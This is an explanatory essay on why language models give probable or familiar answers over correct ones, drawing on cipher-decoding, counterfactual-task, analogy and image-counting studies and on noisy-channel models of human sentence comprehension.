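The models were probably not reciting sentences from memory, because the originals came from very recent news articles. McCoy and colleagues point out that leaning towards probable answers is useful when a text contains typing errors. They present the experiment as evidence about how models work rather than as a display of failure.

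GPT-4 did not always produce the more probable text. It correctly decoded "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", although "thinking" would have been more natural. It also made errors that a preference for probable text cannot easily explain. In one sentence, it decoded "the independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" as "the impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis". The correct sentence is surely more probable and also fits the enciphered letters better, so it is the better answer under Bayes' rule.

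Errors like this could arise because the software builds an answer one token at a time and always takes the most probable next token. Suppose one possible first token has a probability of 0.5, but none of its continuations has a probability above 0.4. Another first token has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9. The most probable complete answer starts with the second token and has a probability of 0.36, but the software takes the first token and produces an answer with a probability of at most 0.20. A model whose probabilities were exactly right could therefore still fail to give the most probable answer.

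### Famous quotations in place of the message

The less a model has learned about a cipher, the less it can infer about the answer from the message, so the prior should have more influence. McCoy and colleagues found an example in rot-10, a shift that people rarely use. The edit distance between GPT-4's answer and the correct sentence averaged 3.4 for rot-13 and 68.4 for rot-10. The sentences were only about 100 characters long, so most rot-10 answers had little to do with the message.

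Many of these answers were well-known sayings. GPT-4 decoded one sentence as "To be or not to be, that is the question" and continued with Hamlet's speech. The correct answer described a doctor of humanities who had founded a university and a newspaper. Another answer began "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and then added a sheep in the background.

In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues explain that a model with almost no grasp of the task would have a nearly uniform likelihood, meaning that every answer fits the message about equally well. Its answer would then effectively come from the prior, and famous quotations are very probable as text. Without a prior, a poor grasp of the cipher would probably produce strings of wrong letters rather than quotations.

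But the likelihood cannot have been completely uniform. The software always took the most probable token, so if the message had no influence, GPT-4 would have given the same answer to every rot-10 message. Some of the sayings also fit the start of the message. For example, a sentence beginning "We are very careful" became "We are what we repeatedly do". The first two words are correct, and the third has the right number of letters. A shift cipher preserves word lengths, so GPT-4 may have used them to choose an opening. Once it had written "We are what we", the rest of the saying was the most natural continuation.

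### People also correct what they read and hear

People often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle. Psycholinguists have explained this with a noisy-channel model, in which a sentence may change on its way from the speaker to the listener. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the formula

P(Sᵢ | Sₚ) ∝ P(Sₚ | Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the sentence the speaker intended, Sₚ is the sentence the listener perceived, and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the same calculation as in the cipher example, with the intended sentence as the answer and the perceived sentence as the message.

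Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested four predictions of this model, and their results supported all of them:

- People should favour a plausible meaning, especially if its wording is close to the sentence they read.
- They should be more willing to assume that a word is missing than that someone added one by mistake.
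- They should correct more when they think that errors are common.
- They should correct less when they expect implausible sentences.

The second prediction follows from counting the possible errors. "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" has eight words, so if one of them drops out at random, it will be "to" one time in eight. Suppose instead that someone meant "The mother gave the daughter the candle" and inserted a random word from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are eight places to put it, so the chance of getting "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is one in 80,000. The factor of 25 in the "owl" example comes from the same kind of count, because a misread letter could have become many others.

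In three experiments, Gibson et al. found that native English speakers were more likely to correct sentences like the one about the candle when the speaker had a foreign accent, which fits the third prediction. Gibson et al. suggest that listeners expect more errors in accented speech and therefore give the prior more weight.

These experiments show that correcting unlikely sentences can be a sensible response to errors. Listeners want to know what the speaker meant, and a speaker who says "gave the candle the daughter" has probably made a mistake. But someone who asks for a rot-13 message to be decoded usually wants the exact words, including any strange ones.

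Researchers also disagree about what causes the human corrections. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some think that people misunderstand the sentence when they read it, while others think that people understand it correctly and make the error later, during the experimenter's task. The disagreement about language models is similar, since a wrong answer could come from a poor task representation or from something that happens afterwards.

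### Should there be any uncertainty?

One objection to the Bayesian defence is that the cipher is not noisy. The prompt gives the shift and every letter of the encoded message, which together determine the answer. Any uncertainty must therefore come from the model, and that uncertainty is a failing even if the final guess is a rational response to it.

This objection is right about ciphers, but it does not refute the calculation. Bayes' rule gives the best guess for a decoder that misreads 1% of letters, but it doesn't explain why the decoder misreads them. Similarly, it is sensible for a person with poor eyesight to guess a word from context, though putting on glasses would be better. For a model, the nearest equivalent to glasses is more computation. Writing out the steps helps, but Prabhakar and colleagues found that output probability still affected GPT-4's accuracy when it did so.

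Making the best guess is also different from reporting it well. In the 1% example, a decoder that answers "own" has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the user needs the exact text, as with a password or a name, the most helpful reply would give both readings. Counting correct answers treats all errors as equally serious and gives no credit for such a reply.

### Which prior is the right one?

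How often a sentence appears on the web may be a poor guide to how often people put it in ciphers. If half of all messages with the words "a bridge of their" ended in "owl" and half in "own", the prior would favour neither word. At a 1% error rate, a reading of "owl" would then be correct 2,475 times for every time the word was really "own".

In the experiment with altered sentences, every message contained an implausible word, so a decoder given this information would do better to follow the letters. GPT-4 didn't have this information, because the prompt only named the cipher and gave one solved example, and the model answered each prompt separately. A fairer test of rationality would state in the prompt that the message contains an odd word, or include several solved examples with odd words. People in Gibson and colleagues' study corrected implausible sentences less when such sentences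 were more common, and a rational model should do the same.

There is a little evidence that examples make a difference. McCoy and colleagues report that models sometimes benefited more from solved examples that resembled the new problem than from examples that did not. The models were still more accurate when the correct answer was probable, so any adjustment was incomplete. The similar examples could also have helped in other ways, for instance by showing the model how to decode particular words.

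In the errors that put words like "decryption" into rot-2 answers, the prompt did change which words were likely, but a request to decode a message is a poor reason to expect the message to be about decoding. A prior that depends on the prompt can therefore be worse than one based on ordinary text.

### Can any bias be called a prior?

Bayes' rule can describe any pattern of answers, so the fact that a model's answers fit the rule does not by itself explain them. A program that replies "banana" to every message fits perfectly if we say that its prior gives "banana" a probability of 1. More generally, if we know how likely a system is to give each answer to each message, we can choose how common the messages are and calculate a prior and likelihood that match its behaviour.

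McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at what David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves and leaves open how the system solves it. They do not claim that models calculate a prior and a likelihood. Finding out whether a model has separate parts for the two quantities would require measurements inside the model.

Researchers can test the account if they fix the prior before they look at the errors. McCoy and colleagues did this by estimating the probability of each sentence with GPT-2 and choosing the regularised answers in advance. The results would have counted against the account if the models had misread "owl" as "awl" or "oil" as often as "own", or had given the correct word more often than the ordinary one.

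Explanations that researchers add after seeing an answer are weaker. If the answer contains "decryption", saying that the prompt must have raised the word's prior only redescribes the result unless someone measures the prompt's effect separately. Some errors, such as GPT-4's GAMENIL for GAMELIN, do not fit an explanation based on priors.

A stronger test would vary the evidence and the prior independently. Replacing some letters of a message with question marks should make a model rely more on its prior without changing which words are probable under that prior. Telling the model that the message is about birds should make "owl" more probable without making the letters any harder to read. If both changes had their predicted effects, it would be much harder to argue that "prior" is just a label for whatever the model gets wrong.

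### Competence and performance

Even a rational guess can hide what a system is able to do. Cognitive scientists use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a system's underlying ability, and performance, its behavior on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" may still know that the past tense of "swim" is "swam."

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence in machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies looked at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

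Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They define it this way to avoid attributing knowledge to a machine. They list three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence in a language model: extra demands in the test, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the model.

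An output prior that overrides a correct decoding would be a case of interference. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Rot-13 uses the same arithmetic to wrap from Z back to A. A network can develop a general method for modular addition and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere until further training removes them.

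The prior may also help the model. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether a failure is caused by the same parts of a system that produce its successes. If it isn't, the failure is only weak evidence about competence. But a preference for probable text probably helps GPT-4 succeed on ordinary sentences. A decoder with no prior that misread 1% of letters would get only about 45% of 80-letter sentences completely right. A prior could raise that score by repairing misread words, but the same repairs would lower the score on sentences with strange words.

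If so, GPT-4's 13% accuracy on improbable sentences may understate how well it can apply the cipher, and its 51% on ordinary ones may overstate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single test result, pass or fail, does not settle whether a model has an ability. People who attribute a model's errors to performance rather than ability should also consider whether its correct answers overstate its ability.

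Comparing models with people also raises a problem of fairness. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should ignore human slips when they assess human competence but count similar slips against models. If competing processes inside a model sometimes prevent it from expressing what it has learned, it may be reasonable to discount some of its errors too. Alternatively, researchers can count the errors of both, but then people must take the same test under matching conditions.

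### Would people make the same mistakes?

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, so they say they cannot make strong claims about how models differ from humans. They note that people also process probable sentences more easily and often do better on a practised task than on a similar new one. Still, they suspect that people are less sensitive to probability, because a person can hold an explicit procedure in mind and apply it to any shift.

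The closest comparison so far is *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which gave 142 people and 46 language models the same questions about everyday events. In one question, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the person or model has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", since the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often got it wrong.

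People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The best models did better, with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, but questions that were hard for people tended to be hard across the models too. This remained true after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for how common the wording was, so probable text does not fully explain the similarity. When a second group of 70 people saw some of the questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness does not seem to explain the human errors.

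These questions have no explicit rule like a cipher's, so they are weak evidence about rot-13. Studdiford and Lupyan mention an earlier finding that is closer to the rot-13 case. People who can correctly state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones are still slow to judge that 798 is even, and they often call it odd. The particular number affects whether they correctly apply a simple rule they know.

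A fair test of people on ciphers would need carefully chosen conditions. With a pencil, a written alphabet and plenty of time, most adults could probably decode "owl" as easily as "own". If they had to say the whole sentence aloud after a few seconds, without writing anything down, many would probably guess from context. Those conditions are closer to the ones McCoy and colleagues set for GPT-4, which had to answer without intermediate steps.

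## Are rare versions of a task hard because of the task or because of the answer?

Everyday arithmetic uses base 10, in which each place in a number is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

A model asked for 25 + 36 in base 9 could answer 61, the base-10 sum, instead of 62 for several reasons. Base-9 sums are rare in text, so the model has had little practice with them. Most texts that contain "25 + 36 =" continue with 61, so the familiar answer competes with the correct one. Base-9 addition may also be harder in itself. In other tasks, changing the rule can also make the correct answer a less probable string, but here 62 is about as common a number as 61.

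### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one convention in each of 11 tasks that models do well, and called the results counterfactual variants. They write a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under conditions w. In the example above, the input "25 + 36" stays the same and only w changes, from base 10 to base 9. A model with a general method for addition should score about the same in both bases.

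A model could also fail because it ignores the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each model what they call a counterfactual comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same instruction. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has not followed the instruction.

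GPT-4 scored as follows on adding two-digit numbers:

| Base | Answer only | With written steps | With steps and 16 solved examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 passed the base-9 check nine times out of ten, so misunderstanding the base can't easily explain a drop of 60 points or more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the other bases may be harder than base 10. Base 11 has an extra digit, and base-9 sums tend to be longer. But GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though base-8 sums are longer still and base 16 has six extra digits. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these scores follow how common each base is rather than how hard it looks.

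The probability of the answer explains little of the difference in accuracy between bases 8 and 9, since sums in both look like ordinary numbers. Solved examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. The gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, with accuracy still about 11 points lower than in base 10.

Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked GPT-4 whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 could always identify the new starting positions. When it wrote out its reasoning steps, its accuracy was 87.8% for ordinary chess and 53.6% for the altered game, where guessing would give 50%. Half the openings in each version were legal, so the correct answers for the altered game were no less probable as text, and the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

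The drawing task suggests that a model may give the familiar answer instead of the correct one. When asked for code that draws a house upside down, GPT-4 wrote code that drew it the right way up. For objects with a usual orientation, human judges accepted 89.5% of its normal drawings but only 44.9% of the upside-down ones. For other objects, the figures were 72.1% and 68.6%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges could mark a drawing wrong for its orientation only if the object had a usual one.

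A logic task shows the same competition and is easier to score. The task was to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises, regardless of whether it was true in the real world. All the models did better when the correct answer matched their own judgement of whether the conclusion was true.

### The same answers under a common and a rare rule

The most direct way to control for the probability of the answer is to choose problems so that a common rule and a rare one lead to the same answers. McCoy and colleagues did this for three pairs of tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

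| Shared answers | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary sentences | Decode rot-13 | 51% | Decode rot-2 | 2% |
| Common seven-letter words | Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Numbers | Calculate (9/5)x + 32 | 44% | Calculate (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

McCoy and colleagues tested the ciphers at every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but fewer than 3% at each of the 22 less common shifts. Because accuracy was so much lower at 2 than at 3, how often a shift appears in the training text probably matters more than how far the letters must be counted. This doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which is by far the most common shift on the web. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain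 a different mix of documents from the web pages they searched.

In the acronym task, the second letters of "aplenty maestro precept strayed figment megaton ascetic" spell PARTIES, but GPT-4 wrote PLEEGET. GPT-4 got PARTIES right when it was the answer to a first-letter problem, so the word itself was not the difficulty. Some of the 73-point gap between the first-letter and second-letter versions may come from tokenization, since a word's second letter is usually inside a token and may be harder for a model to identify. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1-preview did much better on second-letter acronyms.

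The function (9/5)x + 32 converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and many web pages give the same temperature on both scales. The function (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. The two functions need different inputs to give the same answer, such as 302 in the temperature formula and 389 in the other, which both give 575.6. With the answers matched in this way, GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the temperature formula and 1% on the other. McCoy and colleagues also ran a version with the same inputs and different answers, in which GPT-4 scored 33% and 0%. Matching the answers therefore did not shrink the gap.

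Pig Latin gives a different result. People disagree about what to do with words that begin with a vowel, so "art" can become "artway", "artay", "artyay" or "arthay". When GPT-4 translated English into these four versions, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 42% and was higher for more common versions. In this direction the answer depends on the version, so a rare version requires rare strings. When the models translated back into English, the answers were the same sentences for every version, and accuracy did not differ significantly between versions.

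McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model finds it easier to remove an unfamiliar ending than to write one. Answer probability could explain this, but decoding also requires less knowledge of the rule, because the model only has to drop a few letters from the end of a word. They invented a language called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" where Pig Latin adds "ay", so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfruv". GPT-4 was worse at decoding Boar Etruscan than Pig Latin, but the evidence was weaker than for encoding (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001), and the difference for GPT-3.5 was not significant.

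### Sorting forwards and backwards

Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order takes the same comparisons as sorting them into alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues compared this pair with two ways of sorting numbers, and counted how often a large collection of web pages mentions each order:

| Order | Mentions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Reverse alphabetical | 629 | 15% | 32% |
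| Ascending numbers | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Descending numbers | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and both models were much better at sorting words alphabetically. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and neither model's accuracy differed significantly between them. The number results rule out a general difficulty with sorting from high to low.

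The four scores don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the answer, however. A reverse alphabetical list contains the same words as the alphabetical list, but people rarely write lists that way, so it is also a less probable string. Descending lists of numbers, by contrast, are common. Task frequency and answer probability therefore predict the same scores.

One of GPT-4's mistakes suggests that it can slip into alphabetical order when asked to sort words in reverse. The correct answer included "flagrant, fair, exalted, evergreen". GPT-4 began the list correctly but then wrote "evergreen, exalted, flagrant, fair", in which the first three words are in alphabetical order. Counting such runs across all the errors would show how often this happens.

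### Naming the temperature conversion

If a rare task is hard because the model never learned the rule, rewording the request should not help much. McCoy and colleagues tested this with the temperature formula, using three prompts that all gave the same instruction to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. The basic prompt contained only this instruction. Another began by describing the task as converting a number from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A control prompt began with an uninformative description of the task as returning an answer based on an input.

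The test inputs were all temperatures above 500 degrees that were not multiples of 10. People seldom write about such temperatures, and these limits excluded 99.8% of the Celsius and Fahrenheit pairs in a sample of web text. The answers were therefore less likely to be in the models' training data.

Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better when the prompt named the conversion than with either of the other two prompts. Each number had the same correct answer under all three prompts, so how common the answers are cannot explain the improvement.

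McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have learned the formula as a general rule that they apply more reliably when the prompt mentions temperature. Or they may have memorised many pairs of temperatures and need the words "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit" to connect the two numbers. The unusual inputs make memorisation less likely but do not rule it out.

GPT-4's errors look more like slips in arithmetic. With the basic prompt, it gave 1046.4 for an input of 558, when the correct answer is 1036.4. A model that couldn't connect the numbers would probably have been further off, but one could also get this close by adjusting a memorised pair for a similar temperature.

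Both models did significantly better with the control prompt than with the basic prompt, even though the control prompt's opening sentence adds no useful information. This complicates both explanations, because a low score on an unfamiliar task can depend partly on wording unrelated to the rule.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers disagree about whether altered analogy tasks measure the intended ability. In one kind of analogy, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, solved this and other kinds of analogy about as well as people, without any training on the tests.

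Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training text might have contained similar puzzles. They made up an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and changed the puzzles so that letters moved two places instead of one. For example, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", then "t n j r" becomes "t n j a". GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 university students did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet.

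The two exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. GPT-3 stayed close to its original scores on these, and Hodel and West point out that both use only letters already in the puzzle. Two of their printed examples also happen to have the same answer. Removing the extra letter from "t t j q h g" gives "t j q h g", and so does replacing the letter that is out of place in "t j p h g". GPT-3 usually solved puzzles of the first kind but scored below 10% on the second, which require finding the right replacement in the new alphabet. The improbability of the string "t j q h g" therefore does not explain the difficulty.

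Hodel and West also checked whether GPT-3 could use the new alphabet when letters moved only one place. On five of the six types, it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, which they took as a sign that it understood the change. That is a much looser standard than GPT-4's 90% on base 9.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also found that models did worse with altered alphabets. In their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave people and GPT models alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and alphabets made of symbols. The symbols help because they have no customary order to compete with the new one.

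Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the failures came from counting. To solve these puzzles, a model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting through lists. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to look up positions and did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. When it was wrong, 46% of its answers followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's work.

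This reply is persuasive about some of the failures. It fits GPT-3's success on puzzles that need no new letters. It also fits GPT-4's lower accuracy when letters moved two places instead of one, although people did worse on those too. But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. Plain GPT-4 had instructions to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, which could explain some of the improvement. Webb and colleagues also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, because they had to read its varied replies by hand.

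The two sides agree more than it seems. Anyone who knows the ordinary alphabet can continue "i j k l" with "m" from memory, without counting. A model that relies on memory there needs an extra procedure for the new alphabet, so the altered puzzle is harder for it even though the analogy is the same. Hodel and West's results show that GPT-3 lacked a reliable procedure of this kind, but not that it failed to identify the analogy.

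### Familiar objects with an extra part

The competing answer is easiest to see in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

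Five of the best models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, gave the correct count for every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, together with some optical illusions and patterned grids, their average accuracy was 17%, and on the animals' legs it was only 2%. About 76% of all answers would have been correct for the familiar version. The altered animals, such as a puma with five legs, were improbable, but the correct answers were 3 for birds and 5 for mammals. These numbers are very common in text, so improbable answers cannot explain the errors.

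Vo and colleagues then removed the background or replaced it with something less familiar, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. This is good evidence that recognising the subject caused many of the errors. But other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%, so the models had trouble counting as well as a bias towards the familiar answer.

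A simple classifier could count the legs correctly 95% of the time using only the output of the models' image-processing stage, so image processing is not the main source of the models' errors. Unlike in base-9 addition, solved examples did not help with altered animals, and some models responded that the examples might be incorrect.

The effect also occurs when the expected answer comes from the picture itself rather than from outside knowledge. In one test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly 22% of the time and gave the number that fit the pattern 43% of the time.

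A newer test, *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026), found a smaller but still large effect. It paired normal pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and when they were wrong, they mostly gave the usual count. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were not hard to read. The models' higher scores in this test do not prove that models have improved since 2025, because the two tests used different pictures and models.

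### How much difficulty remains when the answer is the same?

When the answers were the same, nearly all of GPT-4's accuracy gap between common and rare versions remained for the ciphers, acronyms and linear functions. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell to 2% when rot-2 replaced rot-13, and to 13% when the cipher stayed the same but the sentences were shuffled. A rare rule therefore lowered accuracy at least as much as an improbable answer did. Decoding Pig Latin is the main exception, since little of its gap remained.

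Even when the answers are matched, the familiar version of a task can still interfere with the rare one, but this seems to have played little part in those three tasks. Applying rot-13 to a rot-2 message would have produced gibberish, whereas GPT-4 usually wrote fluent English. The first letters of the words that should have given PARTIES spell AMPSFMA, which is nothing like the model's answer, PLEEGET. For (7/5)x + 31 with x = 328, GPT-4 answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2 and the Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4. These errors suggest that the model had learned the rare rules poorly. With the altered pictures, by contrast, the models usually gave the familiar answer.

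The effects of a rare task and an improbable answer depend on each other, so the difficulty cannot be divided into a share for each. If a model relies more on the probability of the text when it has learned the rule poorly, as the Bayesian account predicts, an improbable answer should reduce accuracy more under a rare rule than under a common one. The experiments with rot-2 cannot test this, because accuracy of 2% can hardly fall further. A test needs a rare rule that the model sometimes applies correctly, as GPT-4 did when Prabhakar and colleagues had it write out its steps.

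## Does writing out the steps remove the effect?

A language model can decode a cipher letter by letter in its reply, as people usually do by hand. Intermediate steps like these, written before the final answer, are called a chain of thought. They made GPT-4 much better at shift ciphers, but it was still far more accurate when the hidden word was a common one. Researchers compared the steps with the answers in two ciphers and found that GPT-4 worked out the letters of common and improbable words about equally well. Most of the gap in accuracy appeared when it turned those letters into a word.

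### Four prompts for the same shift

This evidence comes from Prabhakar and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The hidden words came from their five bins of seven-letter strings, which range from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "jsxrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, which makes 12,500 messages. They used four prompts, each with one solved example:

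| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to write | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The decoded word | 0% at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | Each letter and its replacement, then the word | 32% on average |
| Letter arithmetic | Each letter's position, a subtraction and the new letter, then the word | Higher than letter by letter |
| Numbers | A subtraction for each number, then the list of results | Nearly 100% |

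In the arithmetic version, a is 0, b is 1 and so on. To decode an f in rot-13, GPT-4 had to calculate 5 − 13 = −8, add 26 to get 18, and look up the letter s. The number version removes the letters. Its solved example turns "5, 6, 13, 11" into "18, 19, 0, 24", which is the same calculation as turning "fgnl" into "stay". GPT-4 rarely failed on the number version, and most of the failures were replies that reached the length limit before it had finished.

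Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could reason well enough to decode shift ciphers almost perfectly. The result is good evidence that it could do the subtraction, but the number version also makes the final answer easier in two ways. No list close to "18, 19, 0, 24" is familiar enough for an output prior to favour it. GPT-4 could also copy the numbers straight from its steps, whereas it had to join separate letters into the tokens of a word. Asking for the decoded letters with hyphens between them could separate these explanations, because the model would not have to join the letters into tokens.

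### What affected accuracy

When GPT-4 wrote out its steps letter by letter, it decoded 70% of the most probable words in rot-13 and 26% of the least probable. Prabhakar and colleagues then used logistic regression to identify which properties of a message predicted success across all shifts, and three of their findings point to different causes.

GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct word was more probable, as expected from an output prior. It was also more accurate on shifts that are common in web text, which suggests that familiarity with a cipher helps even when the model writes out the steps. For a shift of n letters, its accuracy fell as the smaller of n and 26 − n increased.

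Text in rot-n can be decoded by moving each letter back n places or forward 26 − n, so rot-25 needs only one move forward per letter. If a model took the shorter route and each one-place move had a 1% chance of going wrong, it would correctly decode 93% of seven-letter words in rot-1 or rot-25, 75% in rot-4 and 43% in rot-12. GPT-4's accuracy followed this general pattern, falling as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovering at the highest shifts. Memorisation alone would not explain the recovery, because shifts above 20 are all rare. Prabhakar and colleagues call this noisy reasoning, meaning that the model applies a general rule but makes random mistakes in carrying it out.

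GPT-4's accuracy had a peak at rot-13, even though on this account rot-13 should be the hardest cipher because it requires the most moves in either direction. This is the clearest sign that familiarity matters.

GPT-4 wrote only the result for each letter, so its output doesn't show whether it counted through the alphabet. But its mistakes suggest that it sometimes took the shorter way around the alphabet. To decode rot-22, you can move each letter forward 4 places instead of back 22, and GPT-4 often moved letters back 4 places by mistake. It made similar mistakes in rot-20, rot-21 and rot-23.

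All three effects were significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵). That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the 12,500 messages came from only 500 words and the regression had no term for the individual word. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends, but Prabhakar and colleagues analyzed only GPT-4 in more detail.

Better instructions can make rare shifts easier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating task instructions that improved accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. That explanation would help a model apply the rule, but it would not stop the model from turning correct letters into the wrong word.

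### Correct letters, wrong word

To find out where the errors arose, Prabhakar and colleagues joined up the letters in GPT-4's steps and compared the result with its final answer. They give full counts for rot-4 and rot-13, with 100 words from the most probable bin and 100 from the least probable:

| Cipher and hidden words | All letters correct | Final word correct | Correct letters, then wrong word | Wrong letters, then correct word |
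|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 26% | 53% | 7 of 26 (27%) | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| Rot-4, improbable | 21% | 8% | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Rot-13, probable | 16% | 70% | 1 of 16 (6%) | 55 of 84 (65%) |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16% | 26% | 9 of 16 (56%) | 19 of 84 (23%) |

An output prior can correct an error in the steps or introduce one into the answer. In an example from Prabhakar and colleagues, a model's steps produce the letters S, T, A and Z, but it answers STAY. This answer is right if the Z was a mistake and wrong if the hidden word was STAZ.

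When GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in rot-4, it still gave the wrong word 27% of the time for probable words and 67% of the time for improbable words. The counts are small, but chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in a hundred. The difference is even clearer when GPT-4 got letters wrong. It recovered the right word 34 times out of 74 when the hidden word was common, and once out of 79 when it was nonsense.

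When GPT-4 wrote out the letters one by one, it was almost as accurate on improbable nonsense words as on probable words. In rot-4, it got all seven letters right for 26% of the probable words and 21% of the nonsense words, but this 5-point gap grew to 45 points in the final answers. GPT-4 sometimes corrected its mistakes in the final answer and sometimes got a word wrong after writing all its letters correctly. The net effect was to raise accuracy by 27 points on the probable words and lower it by 13 points on the nonsense words, which accounts for the other 40 points. In rot-13, the gap was zero in the letters and 44 points in the final answers.

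Mistakes in the steps were still the main reason GPT-4's accuracy was low, even though they explain little of the difference in accuracy between common and improbable words. Of its 92 wrong answers to the improbable words in rot-4, 78 followed wrong letters in the steps.

Many of the wrong letter sequences were probably close to correct. If GPT-4's letter errors in rot-4 were independent, about half of its wrong sequences for common words would contain only one wrong letter. A word with one wrong letter can still be easy to recognise, as with "marimer" for "mariner". The true share may be lower than half, because GPT-4 sometimes applied the wrong shift to several letters.

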